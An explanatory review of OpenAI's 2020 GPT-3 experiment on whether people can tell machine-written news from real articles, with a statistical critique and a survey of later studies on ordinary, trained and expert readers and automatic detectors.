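# The GPT-3 experiment on human detection of machine-written news articles

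## How OpenAI ran the 2020 experiment and what it found

A language model is a program trained to predict which words are likely to come next in a passage. It can write text by repeatedly choosing among those words. In 2020, OpenAI introduced a language model called GPT-3 and reported a test of whether people could tell its short news articles from real ones. In the test of the largest version of the model, participants correctly identified whether an article was written by a person or the model 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

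*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a family of eight models with the same design. They range in size from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. People usually mean the largest model when they say "GPT-3". All eight are base models, which means that OpenAI trained them only to predict text. Developers of later chat models, such as GPT-4o, train them further to follow instructions and answer users. A base model continues a piece of text, called a prompt, so the user has to write one and hope that its likeliest continuation is what they want.

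### Why failure to tell texts apart counts as quality

Developers train language models to match the text that people write. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if readers cannot tell a model's text from a person's, the training has in some sense worked, and the readers' failure is "a potentially important measure of quality". They also expected the quality of the news articles to correlate with the quality of GPT-3's prompted writing in general. Kreps and colleagues had already done similar work.

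Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) had made the idea precise in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. Their score is twice the lowest error rate that any judge could reach when naming the source of texts, half of them written by people and half by a model. If the model writes exactly as people do, no judge can get below an error rate of one half, so the score is 1. If the model never produces anything a person would write, a perfect judge makes no errors and the score is 0. Readers who are right 52% of the time have an error rate of 48%, which would give the largest GPT-3 a score of 0.96.

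That score is a ceiling, because human readers are not the ideal judge. They have a fair idea of what people write but know very little about what a particular model is unable to write. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a model that can produce only one sentence, but a perfectly good one. A reader who sees that sentence once has no reason to suspect that a machine wrote it. A model that copied human sentences from its training data would pass too. Brown and colleagues ruled out the crudest kind of copying by using real articles that were absent from the training data. Their experiment could not test for lack of variety, since each reader saw only a dozen or so of a model's articles, all on different subjects.

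### The procedure

The researchers arbitrarily chose 25 articles that the news site newser.com had published in early 2020, and took the title and subtitle of each. In earlier work, researchers had prompted models with a plausible first sentence, but news made up a smaller part of GPT-3's training data, and the model often treated such a sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. The prompt for this base model therefore began with three earlier news articles and ended with the title and subtitle of the new one, and GPT-3 continued the pattern by writing the article.

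All eight models were given the same titles and examples. Each generated five articles per title, and a program kept the one whose word count was closest to the real article's. This prevented anyone from choosing the best of the five by hand. It also removed most of the difference in length that might have helped readers identify the machine-written articles. The real articles and the largest model's both averaged 216 words, while the smallest model's averaged 188.

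OpenAI recruited participants through Positly, a service that keeps a list of workers with good records on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It did not select them for experience with AI writing. They all lived in the United States, their mean age was about 38, and they received $12 for a task that OpenAI estimated from pilot runs would take an hour. Around 80 people signed up for each model. Nobody could take part twice, so each person read writing from only one model.

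Each model had two quizzes of 25 articles, and participants were randomly assigned to one of them. Where one quiz had the real article for a given title, the other had the machine-written version. Each quiz included 12 or 13 machine-written articles, and the order of the articles varied by participant. For each article, participants chose one of five answers: "very likely" or "more likely" written by a human, "very likely" or "more likely" written by a machine, or "I don't know". They were told not to look up the articles or their content, and were asked at the end whether they had. Brown and colleagues excluded 97 people for failing an "internet check" question, apparently this one, which left 621 participants.

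A participant who clicks at random scores about 50%, so a result near 50% could mean that people were not trying. To check for this, OpenAI gave another group the same kind of quiz with articles from a control model, a deliberately bad text generator. It had 160 million parameters, wrote without a prompt, so its text was unrelated to the headline above it, and ran with increased randomness, which makes a model choose improbable words more often. Readers were right 86% of the time, so people recruited and paid in this way evidently do the task when it is easy. The check is weaker evidence that the people who read the largest model's articles were trying, since they were different people, but their reading times suggest that they were. Participants spent longer on each article as the models grew, which careless readers probably would not have done. Brown and colleagues fitted the rise with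 a straight line against the logarithm of model size.

### Scoring

Detection accuracy is the share of articles, both human-written and machine-written, whose origin a reader identifies correctly. Brown and colleagues calculated it for each participant, leaving out "I don't know" answers, and then averaged the scores within each group. A participant who answered "I don't know" to 2 of the 25 questions and got 12 right would score 12/23, or 52%. "Very likely" and "more likely" answers counted the same.

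Dropping the neutral answers makes little difference here. If the same person had guessed at random on the two doubtful articles, the expected score would have been 13/25, which is also 52%. Letting people skip the articles they find hardest should, if anything, raise their scores, so excluding neutral answers cannot have produced the result near 50%.

A single accuracy figure does hide something else. The hit rate is the share of machine-written articles that readers call machine-written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human-written articles that they wrongly call machine-written. With half the articles from each source, accuracy is roughly

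(hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2,

so an accuracy of 52% fixes only the gap between the two rates, at about 4 percentage points. Readers who suspect everything, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 76%, get 52%. So do trusting readers with rates of 20% and 16%. The two groups would behave very differently in front of a real newspaper, and the paper does not report the rates separately.

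### The results

Accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest model to 52% for the largest. The table shows 95% confidence intervals, and its last column gives the number of participants left after exclusions.

| Model (parameters) | Mean accuracy | Interval | "I don't know" | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (160 million) | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% | 69 |
| Small (125 million) | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% | 73 |
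| Medium (350 million) | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% | 73 |
| Large (760 million) | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% | 57 |
| XL (1.3 billion) | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% | 65 |
| 2.7B (2.7 billion) | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% | 69 |
| 6.7B (6.7 billion) | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% | 71 |
| 13B (13 billion) | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% | 68 |
| 175B (175 billion) | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% | 71 |

The articles in the first test were about 200 words long, and Ippolito and colleagues had found that people get better at spotting machine text as they read more of it. OpenAI therefore ran a smaller test with longer articles. It took 12 world news stories that Reuters had published in late 2019, averaging 569 words, and had the largest model write versions from their titles and locations, with one other Reuters article as an example. The model's versions averaged 498 words. To encourage closer reading, the researchers added comprehension questions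 and showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart. Accuracy was again 52% for the largest model's articles, with a confidence interval of 48–57%, compared with 88% for the control model's. Readers chose "I don't know" 10.6% of the time, more often than with the short articles.

The averages conceal large differences between articles. Brown and colleagues print the two short articles by the largest model that readers found hardest and easiest to identify as machine-written. The hardest was "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split", which only 12% of answers identified correctly. It is fluent and full of figures, and it attributes its claims to *The Washington Post*. But its body contradicts its subtitle. According to the subtitle, the opponents of gay marriage will leave and form a new denomination, while in the body the people who leave are those who opposed a stricter ban on gay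 clergy. Most readers seem either to have missed the contradiction or to have thought a journalist could have made it.

The article easiest to identify as machine-written, with 61% of answers correct, is about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, who according to the subtitle "pledged to not change for each awards event". The pledge was evidently to wear one tuxedo to all of them. GPT-3's article instead describes a vow not to change as a person, has Phoenix appear at the Golden Globes with a paper bag over his head, and has the television host Megyn Kelly tell him "you can change your mind" three times in a row. Brown and colleagues do not say what made this article easier to identify, but they list factual errors, repetition, non sequiturs and odd phrasing as general signs of machine-written articles. The repetition and muddled story are obvious here, yet about four in ten answers attributed the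 article to a human.

These two figures also narrow down the missing hit rate. If readers identified the easiest article as machine-written 61% of the time, the average hit rate for all 25 must be lower. The false-alarm rate is about 4 points below the hit rate, so it must be under about 57%. This rules out the very suspicious readers in the example above, but not the trusting ones.

### How much the numbers can bear

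For the largest model, the interval runs from 49% to 54%, so the data are compatible with both pure guessing and a small real ability. The paper's phrase "barely above chance" is slightly stronger than the interval supports. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the interval begins at 52%, so readers did slightly better than guessing. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) later found in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* that untrained readers also performed at chance level on GPT-3 text.

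The paper's significance tests compare each model only with the control model, so they do not address this point. They are t-tests, which check whether two group means differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. For the largest model the p-value is about 10⁻³⁴, which is overwhelming but unsurprising evidence that GPT-3 writes more convincingly than a generator built to write badly. Brown and colleagues did not test any model against 50% or compare the GPT-3 models with each other. Judging from the published intervals, the drop from 55% to 52% between the two largest models is about one and a half times its standard error, too little to establish a difference. The fall from 76% to 52% is far too large to be explained by chance variation among readers.

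A more serious weakness lies in the articles. The intervals are based on the spread of participants' scores, so they show only how much the result might vary if other people took the same quizzes. Most people who cite the 52% want to know about news articles in general, and the 25 titles are only a sample of those. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) explains the standard remedy, which is a model that treats both the participants and the test items as random samples, each with its own variation. Ignoring this variation can produce false positives. When Steen and Markert (2021) simulated studies in which people grade machine-written summaries, in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, the usual tests found nonexistent differences up to eight times as often as they should have. Brown and colleagues avoided part of the problem by averaging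 each participant's answers first, but they did nothing comparable for the articles.

Accuracy varied between articles. About 35 people judged each machine-written text, since half of a group took each quiz. If they had all been guessing, accuracy on most articles would have been between 33% and 67%. The Phoenix article, at 61%, fits that range, but the Methodist article, at 12%, is far below it. Its readers were not guessing but had reasons for their answer that misled them. An average near 50% can therefore come from a mixture of articles that fool nearly everyone and articles that fool few people.

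As an illustration, if the 50 texts behind the 52% figure (25 real, 25 generated) varied in difficulty with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the choice of texts would contribute a standard error of 15/√50, or about 2.1 points. Combined with the roughly 1.3 points from the readers, this would widen the interval to about 47–57%. The large drop between the smallest and largest models would still be clear, especially since every model worked from the same titles and was compared with the same real articles, but differences of a few points between neighbouring models could not be relied on.

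This may be why the decline is so uneven. Accuracy drops 15 points between Small and Medium, rises 7 for Large, and then stays around 60% through the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is nearly twenty times the size of Medium but has almost the same score. A batch of 25 generated articles that happened to be unusually easy or hard to identify could move a model's score by several points. The groups of participants may also have differed. The internet check excluded 24 of the 81 people recruited for Large, more than in any other group, and the paper describes random assignment to the two quizzes but doesn't mention random assignment to the models. The data support a general decline in accuracy as models get larger, but they are too rough to show how accuracy changes from one size to the next.

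Brown and colleagues fitted a power law to the results, of the form *ax*⁻ᵇ, where *x* is the number of parameters. This curve falls by the same proportion each time the model grows tenfold, and it does not level off at 50%. If it is drawn through only the two end points, 76% and 52%, it crosses 50% at about 370 billion parameters and predicts 46% for a model ten times the size of GPT-3. Readers would then do worse than chance, which the paper notes is possible in principle if a model's articles consistently impress people more than human ones do. The paper also remarks that many participants scored below 50%, but this is not evidence of such an effect, because guessing alone would put about half of all participants there. The power law can equally be applied only to the part of accuracy above chance, which is 26 points for the smallest model and 2 for the largest. It then predicts 51% for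 the tenfold model. Nothing in the experiment favours either curve, but as models grow, the first predicts that accuracy will fall below chance and the second that it will only approach it.

The paper also contains reporting errors. The main text mentions four language models and the appendix mentions six experiments, while the tables show eight models and nine groups, including the control. The same gender count (46 men, 28 women, 2 others) appears in four rows of the participant table, but it adds up to 76 people, and those groups had 73, 57, 71 and 68 after exclusions. These errors don't affect the accuracy figures, but they suggest that nobody checked this part of a very long paper closely.

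NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has four reviews of the paper on its website. Two praise the news result, and none questions how OpenAI analysed it. The shorter conference version omits the experiment from the abstract and results, and only the statement on broader impacts alludes to it. An outsider would need the individual quiz answers to redo the analysis with the variation between articles included. OpenAI's release repository, *gpt 3*, lists unfiltered samples of the model's writing, the word-scrambling and arithmetic problems from other parts of the paper, and statistics on the training data, but no quiz answers.

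## Later tests with ordinary readers

Without OpenAI's individual quiz answers, other researchers could check the result only by running new tests, as Clark and colleagues did a year later. Like OpenAI, they used the largest GPT-3, American workers from Mechanical Turk and a prompt built from three example texts. They tested stories and recipes as well as news articles, and compared GPT-3 with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Their news came from 15 local newspapers, and the prompt gave the model the article's first sentence as well as its headline. They cut off every text soon after its hundredth word, so readers saw little more than half as much text as in 2020. Each of the 780 participants read five texts and chose among four answers, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", with no "I don't know" option.

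Participants correctly judged whether a person or a machine wrote a text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. For GPT-3's news articles alone, they were right 51% of the time, almost the same as the 52% in OpenAI's experiment.

### The lean towards "human"

Clark and colleagues also published the hit rate, which is missing from the 2020 paper. Readers called only 37% of GPT-3's news articles machine-written. About two thirds of all their answers were "human", which puts the false-alarm rate (the share of human-written articles they called machine-written) at roughly a third. These readers leaned toward answering "human", a bias that OpenAI's figures had not ruled out.

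The 51% also depends on the half-and-half mix of articles. Readers with the same two rates, and so the same ability, would be right about 64% of the time if only one article in ten were machine-written, and about 40% of the time if nine in ten were.

With GPT-2's news, readers correctly flagged 47% of the generated articles and, again, wrongly flagged about a third of the real ones. Accuracy therefore fell because readers noticed fewer of the generated articles, while their suspicion of real ones stayed the same.

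One cause seems to be that people expected machines to write badly. "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up", one participant explained. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 such explanations and found nearly twice as many remarks about form as about content. Participants mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation in 45 of the explanations, although GPT-3 rarely makes such errors. Readers also disagreed about whether grammatical errors, formality or clarity were signs of a person or a machine. Agreement between readers was close to chance.

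Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new participants one of three short trainings before the task. The first was written advice to watch for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. In the second, participants judged three practice texts and saw the right answer with an explanation after each. The third used the same texts but paired each one with a text from the other source, human or machine. Overall accuracy with GPT-3 was 52% after the written advice, 55% after the practice texts with explanations and 53% after the paired texts. Only the second training produced a statistically significant improvement, mostly on stories. On news it raised accuracy by about 2 points. Accuracy on news was slightly higher with the written advice, at 56%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

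The practice texts taught participants little about recognizing machine-written news and mostly made them more willing to answer "machine", whatever they were reading. The share of machine-written articles they identified correctly rose from 37% to 45%, but the share of human-written articles they mistook for machine-written also rose, from about a third to 39%.

### A Danish repeat and an automatic detector

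Almasi and Schiønning (2023), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-3 for Synthetic Danish News Generation*, came closer to the original experiment. They used only news and had GPT-3 write each article from a real headline and subheading. But they trained the model further on 1,209 articles from the Danish news site tv2.dk instead of showing it a few examples in the prompt. They also set it to pick the most probable next word every time, with a small penalty for repetition. The articles were at most 150 words long. In October 2022, 120 adult Danish speakers each judged eight real and eight generated articles, drawn from a pool of 96.

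Readers were right 58.1% of the time, with a hit rate of 53.6% and a false-alarm rate of 37.4%. They identified the easiest article correctly 95% of the time and the hardest only 15%. The hardest was a generated report that Greenland would not apply for permission to drill for more oil, which 17 of its 20 readers thought was real. Even if accuracy varied between articles with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error across 96 articles would be only about 2 points, so 58% would still be clearly above chance.

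Almasi and Schiønning emphasize that every participant mistook at least one generated article for a real one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone with a hit rate of 53.6% has less than a 1% chance of catching all eight generated articles, so we would expect about one person at most to do so among 120 such people.

Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who were "completely sure" of an answer were right 69% of the time, and those who were "fairly sure" 60%. Reading the news often didn't help either. People who had heard of GPT-3 did somewhat better than those who had not, but the few who had worked with it did not.

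An automatic detector classified 92.7% of the same 96 articles correctly. Almasi and Schiønning had trained it from a version of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on 1,218 labelled articles, half of them generated. It caught 47 of the 48 generated articles and wrongly flagged 6 of the 48 real ones. Even two simple programs that used only an article's word counts scored about 80%.

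Almasi and Schiønning acknowledge that the comparison favours the software. The detector had been trained on hundreds of articles by the same model, while 78% of the human readers had never read anything by GPT-3. The model also always chose the most probable word, which leaves an excess of likely words that a program can measure but a reader can hardly see. A setting with more randomness would have reduced that excess and probably produced more of the factual errors that people do notice. Almasi and Schiønning doubt that these choices explain the whole 35-point gap. Still, their result shows what a detector can do when the model and the newspaper are known in advance, which is an easier task than checking articles of unknown origin.

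### One text or two

In both experiments, readers judged one text at a time. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) used the same format for news posts, but showed social media comments in pairs, one written by a human and one by a machine. The human-written news posts were about 50 words long and came from the Facebook and X accounts of news organisations and science publications. GPT-3.5, the chat model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the machine versions from a topic and a word count. The participants, Americans aged 18 to 34, were right about 57% of the news posts, but picked the human comment in 78% of the pairs.

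Chein and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap: social media comments may have a more recognisable style, and seeing two texts together makes the task easier. They did not test the same texts both ways. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgments, gives a rough idea of how much the format contributes. It measures ability separately from any lean towards one answer, with the quantity

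d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who cannot tell the texts apart has a d′ of 0, however suspicious or trusting they are. Chein and colleagues found an average of 0.40 for the news posts. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a reader with that ability and no lean would be right about 58% of the time on single texts and 61% on pairs. The format would then account for about 3 of the 21 points, and most of the gap would come from the comments themselves.

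Readers again leaned towards answering "human" for the news posts. The table gives both rates for the tests so far. The false-alarm rates for Clark and colleagues are calculated from their other figures.

| Test | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, GPT-2 news | 57% | 47% | about 33% |
| Clark and colleagues, GPT-3 news | 51% | 37% | about 33% |
| The same, after practice texts | 53% | 45% | 39% |
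| Almasi and Schiønning, Danish news | 58% | 54% | 37% |
| Chein and colleagues, news posts | 57% | 53% | 39% |

Accuracy varied widely among participants in Chein and colleagues' study. The best tenth were right more than 70% of the time on the news posts, and people who did well on abstract pattern puzzles tended to score higher. Heavy users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake machine-written posts for human ones. In a much less formal test, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked its readers whether each of five opening passages came from a real news story or from ChatGPT. The average score from nearly 1,500 responses was 59.87%, but five passages are far too few to represent news in general.

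### Machine authorship and falsehood

Spotting a machine-written article is a different task from spotting a false one, because people and models can each write both true and false articles. In 2020 the tasks overlapped, because GPT-3 had little more than a headline to work from and had to invent the rest. A reader who noticed a false statement could use it as a clue to who had written the article.

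Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, asked 89 people to rate 20 articles about South Africa from 1, "definitely fake news", to 5, "definitely true news". Ten were real, and the chat model GPT-4o had produced the other ten by inserting disinformation into the real ones, such as anonymous insiders accusing a police commissioner of acting out of a personal grudge. Since every fake was machine-written and every true article human-written, the ratings could not have shown whether readers were detecting falsehood or machine writing.

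They picked up on neither. Schlippe and colleagues report how far the ratings fell from the ideal, which is 5 for a true article and 1 for a fake. Converted back to the original scale, their figures give an average rating of about 3.3 for the true articles and 3.4 for the fakes. South Africans came closer to the ideal than other participants on true articles and fell further from it on fakes, as one would expect from people who rated everything higher. Their average over all 20 articles was 3.45, against 3.04 for the others. This tendency to rate articles as true makes readers look more accurate on true articles, just as a tendency to answer "human" makes them look more accurate on human-written ones.

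In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked participants to rate short pieces of news separately for origin and truth. One slider ran from machine to human, and the other from fake to legitimate. Six models wrote the machine-written texts, including GPT-4o and three much smaller models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Across 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people, origin ratings did not differ significantly between human-written and machine-written texts, and Loth and colleagues concluded that people cannot reliably tell them apart.

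There are too few judgments of human-written texts to support that conclusion. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so perhaps 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human ones. Finding no difference is good evidence that none exists only if the test would probably have detected one. If these readers were as good at telling the sources apart as those in the study by Chein and colleagues, a comparison with 46 judgments on one side would still miss the difference about one time in four. If they were half as good, it would miss it about three times in four. These estimates assume that the 46 judgments were independent, and the comparison would be weaker still if several concerned the same text. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, because it reports a range of 5 to 87 texts per participant, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people come to about two each.

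The result for small models has the same weakness. Every model's average origin rating was between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for models with 7 billion parameters. In 2020, readers were right 60% of the time with the GPT-3 version of about that size. Small models have almost certainly become more convincing since then. But a rating near the midpoint shows that their text passes for human only if human text gets the same rating, and there were few human texts to compare it with.

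*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,438 judgments from the same platform. Here some small models do look easier to spot. Readers rated text by Gemma 7B as more machine-like than text by GPT-3.5, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, although the difference is only about 8 points out of 100.

The same paper suggests that readers confuse whether a text is false with whether a machine wrote it. They recognised machine-written text 58.6% of the time when its content was false, but only 44.6% of the time when it was true, probably because they took signs of falsehood as signs of a machine. Readers who do this will tend to mistake true machine-written articles for human work and suspect a machine when a person has written something false. Readers were right more often about whether content was fake (68.1%) than about whether a machine wrote it (58.4%), but these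 totals may be unreliable. The faster half of the answers were right about authorship 47.8% of the time and the slower half 56.4%, which cannot average to 58.4%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise machine-made text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates from the text studies were clearly above chance. One was 66%, for Hungarian stories, and the other was 85%, for conversations in which participants knew their partner might be a chatbot.

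The standard for "clearly above chance" is strict because Ramos calculated each confidence interval from the number of participants, as if each had given a single answer. Two reviewers of applications to a physical therapy course identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but under this method their results could still be guessing, because there were only two of them. The same method gives an interval of about 49–67% for the Danish test, so that result would count as no better than chance. So would the 57% for news posts, although Chein and colleagues' own analysis puts it ten standard errors above 50%. Treating every judgment as independent would also be wrong, because the same people and texts appear repeatedly and the intervals would be too narrow. But the count of two out of 24 mostly reflects small groups of readers and a method that ignores how many texts each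 of them judged. The review also has little bearing on news, since it covers texts such as restaurant reviews, radiology reports, student essays and personal statements, and lists no study devoted to news articles.

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, ran a larger test with 214 participants and 500 texts in ten genres. Participants were right about 59% of the time, close to the Danish result, and leaned slightly towards answering "human". Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same texts. Participants judged structured and factual formats more accurately than more complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text.

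None of these tests used a model identified as a 2026 release. The most recent figures for news come from a consultancy's public online quiz, which also used an unnamed model. Petrovic (2026), in *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*, reports 1,636 answers from two days in July. Players saw two passages of 30 to 120 words, one from a journalist's story and one from a model's rewrite of it, and tried to pick the machine's. Because the model did not have to make up a story from a headline, players had to rely more on the writing itself. They were right 64% of the time, which corresponds to about 60% on single texts by the calculation used above for pairs.

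These results are weak evidence about the general public because the players chose to take part, learned the right answer after each click, and could play as often as they liked. They were right 55% of the time when they answered within five seconds and 75% when they took 40 seconds or more, though careful players may simply be better at the task. Among the 20 people who finished at least two rounds of ten, accuracy ranged from 45% to 100%. One player got 86 of 90 right, and another got 53% of 130 right.

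## Later tests with experienced and trained readers

A few people do far better than average at this task, like the quiz player who got 86 of 90 right. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) looked for such readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had a chat model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle, length and publication. The models were GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-pro, which works through a task at length before answering. The articles averaged about 730 words, more than three times the length of those in OpenAI's main test.

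The readers were freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork, who earned $2 per article. They saw the articles one at a time, without headlines. For each one, they gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a written explanation. Nobody told them whether they were right.

### Five expert readers

Five freelancers with varied backgrounds judged the first batch, which had 30 human-written articles and 30 by GPT-4o. Four of them did not use language models for writing. They labeled 56.7% of the GPT-4o articles and 51.7% of the human-written ones as machine-written, which gives an accuracy of 52.5%, almost exactly the 2020 figure. Their average confidence was nonetheless 4 out of 5. The fifth reader, who edited machine-written text every day, judged 58 of the 60 articles correctly.

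Russell and colleagues then tested ten more freelance writers and editors who often used language models and had edited their output. Each began with five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where four of them reached the required 90%. These four and the first top scorer became the study's "experts". Their hit rate on the batch was 92.7% and their false-alarm rate was 4.0%, for an accuracy of about 94%.

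The group's 94% was bound to be at least 90%, since nobody who scored lower on these articles could join. But the experts must have had real ability, because someone who guesses has practically no chance of getting 54 out of 60 right. The five experts were also right about 90% of the time on the four later batches, which played no part in the selection.

The study's best-known result is that the experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. This is roughly what voting should achieve. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. Voting does little for weak readers. If each of the five were right 52.5% of the time, the majority would be right only about 55% of the time.

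The table gives each expert's hit rate, followed by the false-alarm rate, for the three batches of undisguised articles.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% / 3% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 7% |
| Expert 2 | 97% / 0% | 80% / 30% | 90% / 10% |
| Expert 3 | 87% / 7% | 100% / 0% | 17% / 0% |
| Expert 4 | 90% / 7% | 97% / 13% | 100% / 0% |
| Expert 5 | 93% / 0% | 93% / 7% | 93% / 0% |
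| Majority vote | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 0% |

Attempts to disguise the machine-written articles in the other two batches did not defeat the majority vote, which was right about all 120 texts.

Expert 3 detected only 5 of the 30 articles written by o1-pro, after detecting all 30 written by Claude. With such a small panel, it is hard to tell whether one in five experienced readers would do this badly on a new model or one in fifty.

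Pangram, a commercial product, was the only automatic detector tried by Russell and colleagues that came close to the panel. Its better version made five errors on the 300 articles, fewer than any single expert. Pangram detected all 30 of o1-pro's undisguised articles, the panel detected 29, and the rival product GPTZero detected 23. None of the three raised a false alarm. Each expert judgment cost $2.82 on average, so a vote of five cost about $14 per article. A reader took six to eight hours to judge a batch of 60.

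### What the experts noticed

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' 1,500 explanations by the kinds of evidence they mentioned. The table lists the most common.

| Evidence | Share of explanations | What experts associated with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and examples in groups of exactly three |
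| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any errors, dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, predictable writing without humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Every source speaks in the same formal voice |
| Clarity | 20% | Over-explanation and irrelevant detail |

These shares show what the experts wrote about, which may not be what they based their judgments on. Most of the experts missed some useful signs. For example, nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's contained someone called Emily or Sarah, but only Expert 1 noticed the names.

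The non-experts often looked at the same features as the experts but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of a machine, while the experts knew which particular words the models overuse. They also expected people to write more correctly than machines, but the human-written articles contained more grammatical errors. They were suspicious of a neutral tone too, and so judged many real articles to be machine-written. These four readers mistook about half of the human-written articles for machine-written, compared with about a third of human-written news in the study by Clark and colleagues.

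The clues the experts relied on sometimes misled them. When they mistook a human-written article for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve". Expert 2 relied heavily on such words and did worst on articles by Claude, which tends to use different words from ChatGPT. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used both often.

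### Choosing between two texts

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also tested people who knew language models well. The 19 students and researchers in language technology judged about 9,000 examples in their native languages. They were right 87.6% of the time on average across nine languages and 16 collections of text. On news, their accuracy ranged from 80% for Vietnamese to 100% for Russian and for some of the Arabic and Italian articles.

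All the news scores, and 17 of the study's 21 results, come from pairs in which one text was human-written and the other machine-written. Judging a pair is easier than judging a single article. The reader of a pair knows that exactly one text is human and only has to decide which seems more human, whereas the reader of a single text has to compare it with a remembered idea of how people and machines write. A general tendency to answer "human" also doesn't lower the score on pairs, because it applies to both texts equally. By the calculation used for the earlier tests with pairs, 80% on pairs corresponds to about 73% on single texts, and 93%, the score on the larger of the two Arabic news collections, corresponds to about 85%.

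Wang and colleagues showed readers single texts rather than pairs only twice. One reader scored 80% on Russian academic summaries, and another scored 50.1% on Arabic tweets, which is chance level. The second reader showed the familiar bias towards judging text to be human-written, recognising 81% of the human-written tweets in Gulf dialect but only 29% of the machine-written ones. Tweets are also very short, so the low score can't be attributed to the single-text format alone. A reader who saw pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles also scored close to chance, at 50.7%.

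Some of the high scores may have come from clues that had little to do with the writing. Machine-written texts often contained bullet points and stray formatting symbols, while the human ones were mostly plain blocks of text, perhaps because of how the researchers had collected them. Some non-English machine texts also lapsed into other languages. Readers mentioned better clues too, such as a lack of specific names, dates and figures and a poor grasp of local culture. Eight of the nine news results come from a single reader each, so they apply only to those readers and the collections they judged, not to such experts in general.

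### Learning from feedback

Neither study trained its readers, although some readers in Wang and colleagues' study saw a few labelled examples first. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether ordinary readers could improve. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then took a passage of about 100 words from each continuation and paired it with one of similar length from the rest of the original. The participants, 254 native speakers with an average age of 24, each judged 17 pairs. A randomly chosen group learned after every answer whether it was right, and the others saw their results only at the end.

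Readers without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback were right 65.1% of the time. The 65.1% is an average over the whole session, including the first few pairs, before anyone could have learned much. In the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair. Centered on the group's average, that trend corresponds to a rise from roughly 55% correct at the start to 75% at the end, though the actual scores fluctuated considerably.

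The improvement is more convincing than the small gains from Clark and colleagues' short trainings, which had mostly made people more likely to answer "machine". That tendency doesn't help when readers compare a pair of texts, so these readers must have become better at telling the texts apart.

Readers' average confidence was a little over 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, with or without feedback. Without feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and readers who gave the highest rating were right less than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were usually right.

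Participants tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, but they found the machine's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption without removing it, which explains part of the difference between the groups. A few people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they had settled on a bad rule and had no feedback to correct it.

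### Why the results differ from 2020

Comparing texts side by side explains some of the high scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, but not those of Russell's experts, who read one article at a time. Longer articles and closer reading are not enough to explain the experts' scores either. The four non-experts read the same articles for the same pay and had to explain every verdict, but their accuracy was close to 50%. Accuracy was also only 52% in OpenAI's test with articles of about 500 words.

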